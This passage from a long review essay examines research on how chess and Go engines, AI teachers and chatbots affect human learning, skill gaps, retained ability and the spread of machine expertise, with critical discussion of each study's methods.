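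Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a group without the technology from the change in a group with it. In an invented example, if Western ratings rose by an average of 20 points after 1977 and Soviet ratings by 9, the estimated effect would be 11 points. Anything that raised ratings equally in both regions, such as better chess books, would cancel out. The real calculation compared players with their own earlier results and adjusted for age and calendar year.

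*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, estimates an effect of 11 Elo points. The paper describes this as 11 points a year, but it is a difference in average level between players with and without access. Someone who gains 11 points on a former equal should score 51.6% against them instead of 50%.

The timing supports the result. Western and Soviet ratings followed similar paths before 1977, Western players moved ahead while only they had chess computers, and the difference faded after 1989. By then Soviet players could also travel more easily to foreign tournaments, so computers may not explain all of their catching up.

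The players' moves provide weaker support. With access to chess computers, players' average loss fell by 0.36 centipawns per move, too little to distinguish from no change. It fell by 0.71 centipawns when they played white and 0.38 when they played black. Gaessler and Piezunka had expected a larger gain with white, because early machines always opened the same way, which made them dull opponents for anyone practising with black. But the difference between the colours could be chance. In games between Western and Soviet players, access raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, more than an 11-point rating gain would normally produce.

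The 11-point estimate may understate how much a machine helped someone who trained with it, for two reasons. First, the researchers knew only where players lived, so their average includes Western players who never used a chess computer. A 1987 market survey estimated that about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned one. Ownership was probably higher among tournament players, but if half of them used a machine and the rest gained nothing, the effect per user would be 22 points. Second, Western players met Soviet players regularly but also played many games against other Westerners who had the same machines, so their ratings would miss some of the gain they shared.

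### Who gained from the machines

The gains went mainly to players rated below the best machine on sale that year. Early machines played like amateurs at best, so they could help only the weaker tournament players, while later ones reached grandmaster strength and beyond. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* explains that players learn less from a machine weaker than themselves because they can anticipate its moves.

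To check this, Gaessler and Piezunka repeated the analysis as if the machines had been 250 or 500 points stronger than they were. The effect shrank and often became indistinguishable from zero, as it should if the real threshold mattered. One weakness is that they sorted players by their ratings in the same year as the ratings they were trying to explain, so a player who improved enough could drop out of the group the machine was supposed to help.

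Players with fewer chances to practise against people also gained more. The benefit of access to the machines was about 25% smaller in countries where the number of chess events per player over the previous five years was one standard deviation higher. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they had been using some tournaments as practice. A national average is a crude guide to whether a particular player had anyone to practise with, but both results suggest that the machines were replacing scarce human opponents.

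It is less clear that chess computers narrowed the gap between strong and weak players. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings rose by 7.1 points among active Western players and by 14.8 among Soviet ones. The gap grew in both regions, but more slowly in the West, where players had chess computers. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers made competition more equal, which is reasonable only if it means that the gap might have grown faster without them. Their comparison has no margin of error, and other differences between the two regions could have contributed to the result.

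Even the weaker players in the sample had ratings of around 1800 or higher, well above a beginner's level. Gaessler and Piezunka had no data on amateurs, but they expect that amateurs gained even more because machines overtook them sooner.

Training with a machine also gave players less practice at punishing blunders. Human opponents occasionally blunder because they are tired or lose concentration, but machines did so much less often. In games between the two regions, an opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by 29.6 points for those with access.

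That difference is small, and players with access still won more often overall. Their advantage was 7.7 points in games without a blunder and 4.9 points in games with one. Some of the narrowing may be unrelated to training, because a blunder by either player often decides the game, so other advantages matter less.

### Optional analysis on Lichess

Lichess lets anyone have Stockfish review a finished game for free. The review shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) examined whether people who used this feature improved.

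Lichess shows whether a game has been analysed, but not who requested the analysis. The researchers therefore chose games against bots, where the human player had almost certainly requested it. They collected 403,010 such games by 52,251 people, up to the first 50 from each, and used Stockfish to score the accuracy of every game out of 100. Only 29% of the players had any of these games analysed.

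The main difficulty is self-selection. Suppose one player studies puzzles every evening and has her losses analysed, while another plays a few games on the bus and never reviews them. If the first improves more, simply comparing the two will make the analysis look responsible, although the puzzles may have caused the entire difference.

Comparing each player only with her own earlier games controls for fixed differences such as talent, but not for changes in motivation. Someone who becomes enthusiastic about chess in March may analyse more games and practise more that month, and would have improved even without the analysis.

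Players requested analysis after 21% of the games they won or drew but only 11% of those they lost, although they presumably had more to learn from their losses. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to review the games they lost.

Riedl and Bogert tried to correct for motivation with a method called a control function. It works in three steps:

1. Predict whether a player will have a game analysed, using factors that should affect learning only through the analysis. The researchers used whether the player had ever used the feature before, and how many games other people had analysed that day, which might fall when the service was down.
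2. Subtract the prediction from what the player actually did. The remainder reflects reasons that the researchers could not observe, including motivation.
3. Add that remainder to the model that predicts accuracy in later games.

In simplified form, the final model is

accuracy = β × (earlier games analysed) + γ × (remainder) + other factors

β is the effect of the analysis itself, and γ is the effect of motivation and anything else in the remainder. The other factors include the player's rating, experience and time on the site. The researchers made a similar correction for losing, because players who make little effort may lose more games and also be less likely to review them.

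Before the correction, each analysed loss was associated with a rise of about 0.05 accuracy points in later games, and each analysed win or draw with a fall of the same size. These cancelled out, so the total number of analysed games had no measurable effect. After the correction, the two separate effects also fell to zero. Riedl and Bogert conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much by other means.

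That conclusion depends on the factors used in the first step, which are open to question. One of them, when a player first used the feature, partly records the behaviour it is supposed to predict, because nobody can have had a game analysed before then. Keen players probably also discover the feature sooner. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that their method cannot directly test whether such factors are suitable.

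The study also covers a short period. Players took an average of 53 days to reach 50 games against bots, whereas Go professionals improved over years. The study is good evidence that motivation can make analysis look more useful than it is, but it isn't good evidence that analysis has no lasting value for people who study it seriously.

### Did the analysis widen the gap?

Riedl and Bogert also estimated that players in the stronger half gained 0.037 accuracy points per analysed game, while those in the weaker half gained 0.021. They argue that stronger players used the feature more, and more productively, because they were more willing to look at their losses. They therefore conclude that access to AI widens the skill gap.

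These estimates do not include the correction for self-selection. If the analysis had no effect, removing it from the site would not change the gap between strong and weak players. Riedl and Bogert say their figures describe how skill developed in practice, whatever the cause, and leave open whether motivated players would have used something else instead. The evidence therefore shows that stronger players who used the feature improved more, but not that the feature caused this.

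The difference is also tiny. After ten analysed games each, a player in the stronger half would have pulled ahead by an extra 0.16 points on a scale where the average game scores 88. Most players had far fewer than ten games analysed, and the average was 1.2. Small advantages could add up over years, but the study did not follow players long enough to show this.

### Less variety in openings

If many players learn from the same engine, they may also start to play alike. Riedl and Bogert tested this by measuring how evenly players spread their games across the standard catalogue of chess openings and checking whether that variety changed when Lichess updated its software.

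They examined 42 major updates between 2020 and 2023. The release notes for 24 of them contained the word "analysis", and they treated the other 18 as unrelated to AI feedback. They compared the 15 days before each update with the 15 days after it, and did the same for 100 random dates on which no change should have occurred.

| Event | Change in variety, 15 days either side | Change in variety, 30 days either side |
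|---|---|---|
| Update related to analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Unrelated update | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Random date | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.04 (could be chance) |

The changes are in standard deviations of the daily measure. Variety fell after analysis-related updates and rose after the others, perhaps because some of the others improved puzzles and other practice tools. Individual players, especially strong ones, also became slightly more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games after using more AI feedback.

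This is better evidence of cause and effect than the skill-gap result, since most players would not have known when an update was coming. But a mention of "analysis" in the release notes doesn't show that an update led more people to use the feature. The updates also came close together. Forty-two windows of 30 days total 1,260 days, but the study period lasted only about 920, so some days must have counted as both "after" one update and "before" another. Riedl and Bogert allowed for this overlap in their margins of error, but it still makes the effect of any one update harder to isolate.

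It is also unclear how much of Lichess the result describes. The paper presents the measure as covering the whole site but excludes days with fewer than 100 games. Lichess hosts about 3 million games a day, so a cutoff that low suggests the measure probably covers only games against bots.

Less variety isn't necessarily bad for the players, since they may be dropping poor openings, a possibility that Riedl and Bogert could not fully exclude. It is also consistent with the greater novelty of professional Go openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* notes that earlier research on board games linked AI to both novelty and convergence onto fewer patterns.

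### An AI teacher for Go students

*Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Gender Equality?* (Bao, Huang and Lin) describes how the organisers at a Go training agency in China replaced a random subset of human teachers with an AI teacher, so students did not choose whether to learn from AI. Students attended two online sessions a week, each with a tournament and a review of their games. The AI teacher, a cartoon character with a voice, conducted the reviews for one group, while people continued to teach the other.

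The two groups had been improving at the same rate before the change. Afterwards, the students with the AI teacher improved significantly faster. Boys had started well ahead of girls, but girls with the AI teacher improved faster than boys did, and after five months their performance was similar.

The researchers think the teachers' emotions may explain why the gap closed. In recordings of the lessons, human teachers showed more positive and fewer negative emotions towards boys and stronger players. Students' later results correlated with the emotions their teachers had shown. The AI teacher received no information about a student's sex, and the emotions it displayed varied less.

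The comparison is strong evidence that changing teachers helped, but it can't show why. Students also said the AI teacher gave them useful statistics and interactive features, and they preferred its appearance to that of the human teachers, girls more strongly than boys. A human teacher with the same analysis tools and a more even manner might have achieved much of the same improvement.

This gap was between boys and girls, and it need not change in the same way as the gap between strong and weak players. If the strongest girls had made most of the progress, the average girl could have caught up with the average boy while the weakest students fell further behind. But human teachers had also favoured stronger students, so a more even-handed teacher might have helped weaker students of either sex.

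### Can one explanation cover all the results?

The studies differ in almost every way that could affect which players gain. The table includes the earlier findings on Go professionals and on draws in tournament chess.

| Study and population | Technology | How people came to use it | Outcome measured | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaessler and Piezunka: tournament chess players, 1970–2000 | Home chess computers | Their own choice, once on sale in their region | Elo rating | Mainly players weaker than the machines, and more where events were scarce |
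| Choi and colleagues: Go professionals, 2015–2019 | Superhuman Go programs | Their own choice, under competitive pressure | Quality of opening moves | All levels, the weakest slightly more; the young more than the old |
| Ben-Moshe and Genesove: tournament chess players, 2015–2023 | Possibly a stronger free engine | Their own choice; use unknown | Draw rates, converted into rating points | Apparently all levels, the weaker more |
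| Riedl and Bogert: Lichess players | Engine analysis after games | Their own choice, game by game | Accuracy in later games | Nobody on average after correction; stronger players more before it |
| Bao and colleagues: Go students | AI teacher | The training agency's choice | Performance in later games | Boys and girls, girls more |

One possible explanation is that AI narrows the gap when nearly everyone uses it or when good training had been scarce, and widens it when use is optional. The Go students fit this explanation because they did not choose their teacher. Go professionals probably fit too, since competition gave them a strong reason to use the programs. Chess computers gave practice to people who lacked opponents. On Lichess, by contrast, the analysis was optional and most players ignored it.

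The chess computers are a problem for this explanation because using one was optional, and the 1987 survey suggests that most West German chess players did not own one. The scarcity of human opponents could account for the narrowing, but an explanation that allows either widespread use or scarce training can fit almost any narrowing after the fact. It also leaves out how much each user learns, which matters as much as how many people use the technology.

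A group's average gain is the share of its members who use the technology, *u*, times the average gain per user, *g*. The change in the gap between the stronger and weaker groups is therefore

Change in gap = *u*(strong) × *g*(strong) − *u*(weak) × *g*(weak)

Suppose 60% of strong players use a program and gain 10 rating points each, while 20% of weak players use it and gain 50 each. The strong group gains an average of 6 points and the weak group 10, so the gap shrinks by 4 even though strong players are three times as likely to use the program. If every user gained 20 points instead, the strong group would gain an average of 12 and the weak group 4, so the gap would grow by 8.

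This suggests a simpler reason for the results with chess computers. The early machines could teach the best players very little, so the gap would have narrowed even if every master had owned one. Stockfish can find mistakes in anyone's play, so the best players can now learn from it too, and weaker players could fall behind. But the machine's strength can't explain everything either, because Go programs were also better than every professional, and the weakest professionals still gained slightly more than the strongest.

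The effect may also depend on how much work the learner has to do. As Yao points out, a chess computer replaces the opponent, but the player still has to practise. Analysis after a game, however, supplies the answers, and a player can look through them without working anything out. Riedl and Bogert suspect that some people mostly enjoy replaying their wins, but they had no measure of how carefully anyone studied.

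Yao's own study of 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces suggests this distinction can separate stronger learners from weaker ones. Yao looked for signs of AI use during practice, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had appeared on those contests' entry lists, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

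These results fit the idea that optional use widens the gap, but AI use was inferred from how people practised. Codeforces also does not enforce a ban on AI in its own contests, so some ratings may reflect assisted performance.

Optional use cannot be the only cause of widening. In professional Go, younger players gained more than older ones while the gap between the strongest and weakest professionals narrowed. Widespread use might explain the narrowing by skill, but not the difference by age. Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers received access to AI. In a later task without it, only senior lawyers did better than the comparison group, so the more experienced lawyers benefited more even though the researchers had decided who received access.

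The answer can also depend on which groups a study compares. In the education experiment *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), students with high grades gained no more from a chatbot than those with lower grades, and differences linked to prior knowledge shrank. But a new gap opened between students who were good at getting useful answers from the chatbot and those who weren't. Novices with that skill could overtake other students, while novices without it remained behind.

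## What do people retain when the AI is taken away?

People who can get answers from an AI while they practise often do worse alone afterwards than people who can't. In one careful experiment, though, students learned more with a chatbot, and a few experts have used what they learned from a machine in unaided play. How much people retain seems to depend on how much of the thinking they still do themselves, but that is hard to test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that researchers can assign an AI tool at random, but none of the studies it reviews assigned who did the thinking.

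### A chess course with one extra button

The best evidence from games is a 12-week experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, which Poulidis describes in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge). Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had at least a year of training, and that about half were 18 or younger.

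Everyone trained on the same app, against an engine that matched their level. According to the researchers' project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app flagged positions with an important opportunity but did not reveal the move. After the student moved, it either confirmed the choice or showed and explained the better move. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

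When the students later played without AI, those who had trained without the AI button had improved by 64%, and those who had trained with it by 30%. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, a gap remained in tests several weeks later. But during training, students with the button had done better in their practice games, until the others eventually caught up.

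Students pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They knew this was a bad habit. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what training they would want in future, 40% of the group with the button chose a version with no tips.

Both groups had AI help, so the experiment shows the harm done by the button but provides little evidence about AI training in general. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than students who had not taken part, but that comparison was not randomized, and the students who did not take part may have been less motivated.

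Some of the harm came from playing less. Students with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made their successes less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that drop would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. On that rough assumption, a little under half of the gap came from playing less and the rest from learning less per game.

The researchers also found that the damage came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with very easy or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. This finding is less secure than the main result, because students chose when to press the button. Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the course lost less from having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones.

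### Cheap help and expensive help

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that assigning people help can have a very different effect from what the habits of people who choose help would suggest. In each puzzle, the 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which some of them could request help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Everyone saw the full solution after finishing each puzzle.

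The researchers randomly assigned the penalty for requesting help. People earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another, while a third group had no help available. People with the lower penalty asked for help about twice as often as those with the higher one.

| Group | Gain in correct objects per minute, first to last phase | Seconds per puzzle in last phase |
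|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 | 112 |

The gains fall in the order one would expect if help displaced learning. But chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between no help and cheap help almost one time in ten. The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger. In the last phase, people who had used cheap help were as accurate as the others but took longer.

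Participants who had asked for help at least once placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Self-selection could explain the difference, since people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help and to score poorly later. Of the 75 people who never asked, 42 had no help available and 33 chose not to use it.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much time people spent working on puzzles before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, but the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. Each extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The result is only just distinguishable from zero, and because people chose when to ask for help, the researchers describe it as an association.

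### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" to get it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The comparison group did the same problems without AI throughout.

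| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by asking for the answers. The exclusions, which included a few people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The better estimate comes from the repeat, in which the researchers tested everyone without AI beforehand and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

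A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in each experiment the extra skipping by people who had lost the AI was about half as large as their shortfall in problems solved. Some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be reduced willingness to try. Participants received a flat fee, and a commenter linked from Glessmer's post objects that this gave them little reason to think hard once the help disappeared. The comparison group received the same fee, so pay alone can't explain the difference, but people with more at stake might have skipped less.

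In the repeated fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot. Those who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose their own approach, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. The 37 people who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%, while the comparison group, which had not used AI either, solved 77%. That difference must come from chance or from the kind of person who declines help. Either could also explain much of the gap between hints and answers, even though the groups had similar scores on three easy problems beforehand.

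Participants took all of these tests within minutes of losing the AI. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

### Students who learned more with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which computer rooms could use AI, and proctors watched both groups. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been given access scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points above the other group's average of 50.0% and also wrote better essays without AI.

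Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues did not warn participants that they would lose the chatbot, whereas Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their performance would affect their pay. Their students with AI also spent as long on the task as those without it, while the chess students with the button played fewer games. Finally, their tests asked about facts and concepts, which a good explanation can supply directly, while finding a chess move or working through a fraction takes practice.

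Students used the chatbot most often to explain concepts. Those who used it as a tutor still had their advantage a week later, while those who mainly had it write for them did not. But the students again chose how to use it, and the second group made up only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

### Contests that ban AI

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how years of practice with AI affect skill. Yao tried to find out by comparing Codeforces practice records with results in contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. As described earlier, ordinary users who showed signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, but there was no clear difference among people on the entry lists of two elite contests.

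Results from one of those contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, suggest the opposite. Among contestants who joined Codeforces in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on higher-scoring teams. Chance would produce an association at least that strong about 5.5% of the time. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, eliminate people who let it do their practice for them and leave those who use it to practise better.

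A simpler possibility is that the programmers improved without AI, which would produce the same signs in practice and also help their teams score higher. The shift in practice habits did not closely coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The study therefore can't establish whether AI helped these contestants, although it measures their performance where AI was unavailable.

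Yao also cites two cases in which AI became unavailable to people who already knew their jobs. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. In the other case, customer-service workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. The cases suggest that existing skill can decline or improve after people work with AI.

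### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In the experiments so far, the AI helped people with tasks that many humans can already do. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess ideas that might be new to everyone. Their students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers first had to find the ideas inside AlphaZero. They represented each one as a vector, **v**, a list of numbers that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. If **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ stand for the network's activity at step *t* of the better and worse lines, they looked for the simplest vector that satisfied

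**v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*) at every step *t*

The pattern is then at least as strong throughout the line AlphaZero chose as in the one it rejected. For plans that prevent something, it is at most as strong. The "simplest" vector is the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero.

Most vectors found this way were no use for teaching. Schut and colleagues kept only those representing ideas that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned but could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then dropped 27% of the remainder because those vectors did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

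Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages and never told the players what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
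| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each idea counts as a single observation, results this mixed imply a standard error of about 0.3. Even with the larger error, the average gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

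What the grandmasters learned is less clear. They may have mastered the particular ideas or, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, simply learned to look for stranger moves than usual. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers made that comparison when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters. The players also knew that each puzzle contained something worth finding, a cue they don't get during a game. The researchers fairly call the study a proof of concept.

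### An amateur who beat KataGo

A much simpler piece of machine knowledge had a more dramatic effect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well. The winning plan is roughly to surround a group of KataGo's stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board.

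Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the program's games and learned to carry out the plan himself. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he also won 6 of 9 against Leela Zero, another strong program. Even the world's top-ranked professional, playing conventionally, needed a two-stone handicap to win his 2026 match against KataGo.

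The program that found the weakness had played more than a million games. Pelrine described the method as "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, in Financial Times remarks quoted by Mezha.Media. His results show retained skill, but he was an expert player who knew the research closely, so they don't show how easily a beginner could learn the method.

### Why help may not teach

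One likely reason is that recognising a good move is easier than producing one. In one of the AlphaZero puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king position, which made a later queen sacrifice work. A strong player can follow this plan when shown it, but to use it in a game they have to think of it themselves.

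The difference can be put in numbers. To find a move alone, a player has to consider it and then judge it correctly:

chance of finding the move = chance of considering it × chance of choosing it once considered

Suppose a player considers the best move in 30% of difficult positions and, when she does, chooses it 90% of the time. She then plays the best move in 27% of difficult positions. If studying answers makes her judgement perfect but doesn't bring more good moves to mind, she improves only to 30%. If practice doubles how often she considers the best move, she improves to 54%, even if her judgement stays the same.

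The grandmasters' comments fit this account. One called AlphaZero's solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But none of these experiments measured recognition and production separately, so the account is plausible but unconfirmed. Researchers could test it directly by training players by showing them the AI's moves, then asking some to pick the best of several moves and others to find it unprompted.

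The experiments better support a related claim, that people learn more from feedback after an attempt than from an answer before it. In the chess course, the logic puzzles and the fractions experiments, both the AI groups and the comparison groups saw correct answers after making mistakes, but only the AI groups could also get help before trying. Random assignment in the chess course shows that adding this option reduced learning, and the repeated fractions experiment also suggests this.

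However, no experiment gave one group the answer before they tried a problem and another group the same answer afterwards. The chess students with the button saw more answers and played fewer games, so timing was not the only difference between the groups. Feedback after an attempt does not guarantee learning. Riedl and Bogert found no average benefit from optional game analysis on Lichess after correcting for motivation.

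Partial help may avoid some of the damage. In the school mathematics trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), a third group used a chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions. According to Fan, these students scored 127% higher than the comparison group in practice and showed no detectable loss on the later exam. They also showed no clear gain in what they could do alone. Because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot, this is stronger evidence about hints than the choices people made in the fractions experiment.

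The idea that a compact rule transfers more easily than broad judgement has the least experimental support. It fits both Pelrine's wins and the way backgammon players adopted a new opening move after reading about TD-Gammon's analysis. AlphaZero's ideas were harder to put into words, and even world champions solved only about half the puzzles after studying those ideas. But these cases also differ in game, learners and study time, and nobody has taught similar people a rule and a broader skill under the same conditions. The dispute over whether Go professionals memorised patterns or gained judgement is hard to settle for much the same reason.

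A rule may also work only in narrow circumstances. Pelrine's plan depends on a blind spot that KataGo and some other programs share. The plan would probably achieve little against a strong human player, who would notice being surrounded.

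## How fast does machine expertise spread?

The public got a superhuman Go program 11 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but professionals' openings were still improving almost three years after that. The delay before people can use a new machine is therefore a poor guide to the delay before they learn from it. Forecasts about present-day AI need to account for both delays, because by most measures freely downloadable models now match the best commercial ones within about two to seven months.

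### Four steps

Machine expertise usually spreads in four steps:

1. Someone shows that a machine can do a task.
2. Other people can get such a machine.
3. They use it.
4. What they can do on their own changes.

Each step adds a delay, so

time from demonstration to changed skill = access lag + use lag + skill lag

The second step often has an exact date, such as a program's release, but the third and fourth don't, because people start using a program and learn from it at different times. To date those steps, researchers have to pick a threshold, such as half of a population having used the program. If only a third of people ever use it, that threshold is never reached, even if a keen minority changed within weeks.

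| Technology | Shown | Available | Used | Own play changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Go programs | March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | February 2017: Leela (11 months) | By leading professionals during 2017 | Openings improve from 2017 |
| Neural-network chess engines | Late 2017: AlphaZero | September 2020: Stockfish 12 (almost 3 years) | Large chess sites adopt it within months | More draws after the pandemic, but the cause is uncertain |
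| Chess computers in the Soviet Union | 1977: on sale in the West | About 1989 (12 years) | Unknown | Soviet players catch up after 1989 |
| TD-Gammon | 1992: its analysis of an opening move appears in print | 1995: IBM releases it (3 years) | By very few players before 1995 | Almost everyone has changed that move by 1995 |

In backgammon, the fourth step came before the second, because players could read TD-Gammon's conclusion in a magazine.

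### What caused the delays

DeepMind published an article about AlphaGo's method but did not release the program. Choi and colleagues report that Leela's developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, had no interest in playing Go and wanted to understand how deep learning worked. The 11-month wait was therefore roughly the time an outsider needed to build a similar program from a published description. If DeepMind had also kept the method secret, Go players would probably have waited longer.

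Leading professionals quickly started using the new programs. Shin Jin-seo, who later won the handicap match against KataGo, said in 2019 that he had used them since 2017. The South Korean national team trained with Leela Zero, which appeared a few months after Leela.

AlphaZero also stayed inside DeepMind, but secrecy explains only part of the wait for Stockfish 12. From 2018, chess players could download Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that used AlphaZero's approach. According to Anicker, it overtook the best conventional engine in 2019. But Leela needed a powerful graphics card to play at full strength, while Stockfish 12 ran well on a laptop. A grandmaster with the right computer could therefore have had neural-network analysis about two years before a club player with an ordinary one.

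Some of AlphaZero's ideas spread faster than the software. Chess players traditionally fought for the centre of the board and regarded early pawn moves at the edge as slow and risky. AlphaZero and Leela often pushed those pawns to restrict their opponents, and Anicker reports that grandmasters adopted the strategy almost immediately.

Soviet players had the longest wait in the table because of a trade embargo and the lack of a competitive Soviet machine. In the West, price slowed the spread. Choi and colleagues note that the first chess computer cost $200 in 1977, or about $1,000 in today's money. Ten years later, only about one in six West German chess players owned a chess computer. The Go programs were free, and players in every country could get them at nearly the same time.

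Chess players who already had engines did not always trust them. Anicker quotes a former world title challenger who recalled in 2024 that, ten years earlier, he would happily have used a laptop and his own knowledge against a supercomputer. By 2024 he doubted he could improve on a supercomputer's play even with one to help him. Strong players could once correct an engine's strategic mistakes, so some of the delay in trusting machines may reflect sound judgement about their weaknesses.

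Custom also affected how fast machine expertise spread. Commentators on the live broadcast of the 2013 world championship worked without an engine to give a human view of the games, although any viewer who had one could catch their mistakes. This was 16 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but live video commentary was still fairly new. Commentators soon stopped working without engines, and the 2014 championship broadcast included a bar that showed the engine's evaluation but not its preferred move.

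Go professionals in Japan improved less than those in China and South Korea. An expert told Choi and colleagues that people in Japan regard the game as an art form, which the researchers think partly explains the slower adoption of AI there. Older professionals also learned less than younger ones. The researchers suggest that they may have been more reluctant to take advice from an algorithm and less used to working with new technology. Both explanations come from studies of other occupations, and nobody has tested them on Go players.

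### New Go openings, less variety

Professional Go players quickly abandoned openings they had relied on for years once programs favoured different ones. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined standard sequences, or *joseki*, using about 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 professional games between 2003 and 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the quarter of the board where play first developed.

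The most popular pattern in the years after Leela had almost never occurred before, but its share soon reached 18.7%. Four of the top five patterns had previously been rare, and the old favourites quickly fell out of use. The study has no comparison group of players without access to the programs, but the old patterns had been stable for so long that ordinary changes in fashion are an unlikely explanation.

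Variety fell at the same time. Before Leela, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of the total each year. Afterwards, their share climbed as high as 37%. The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

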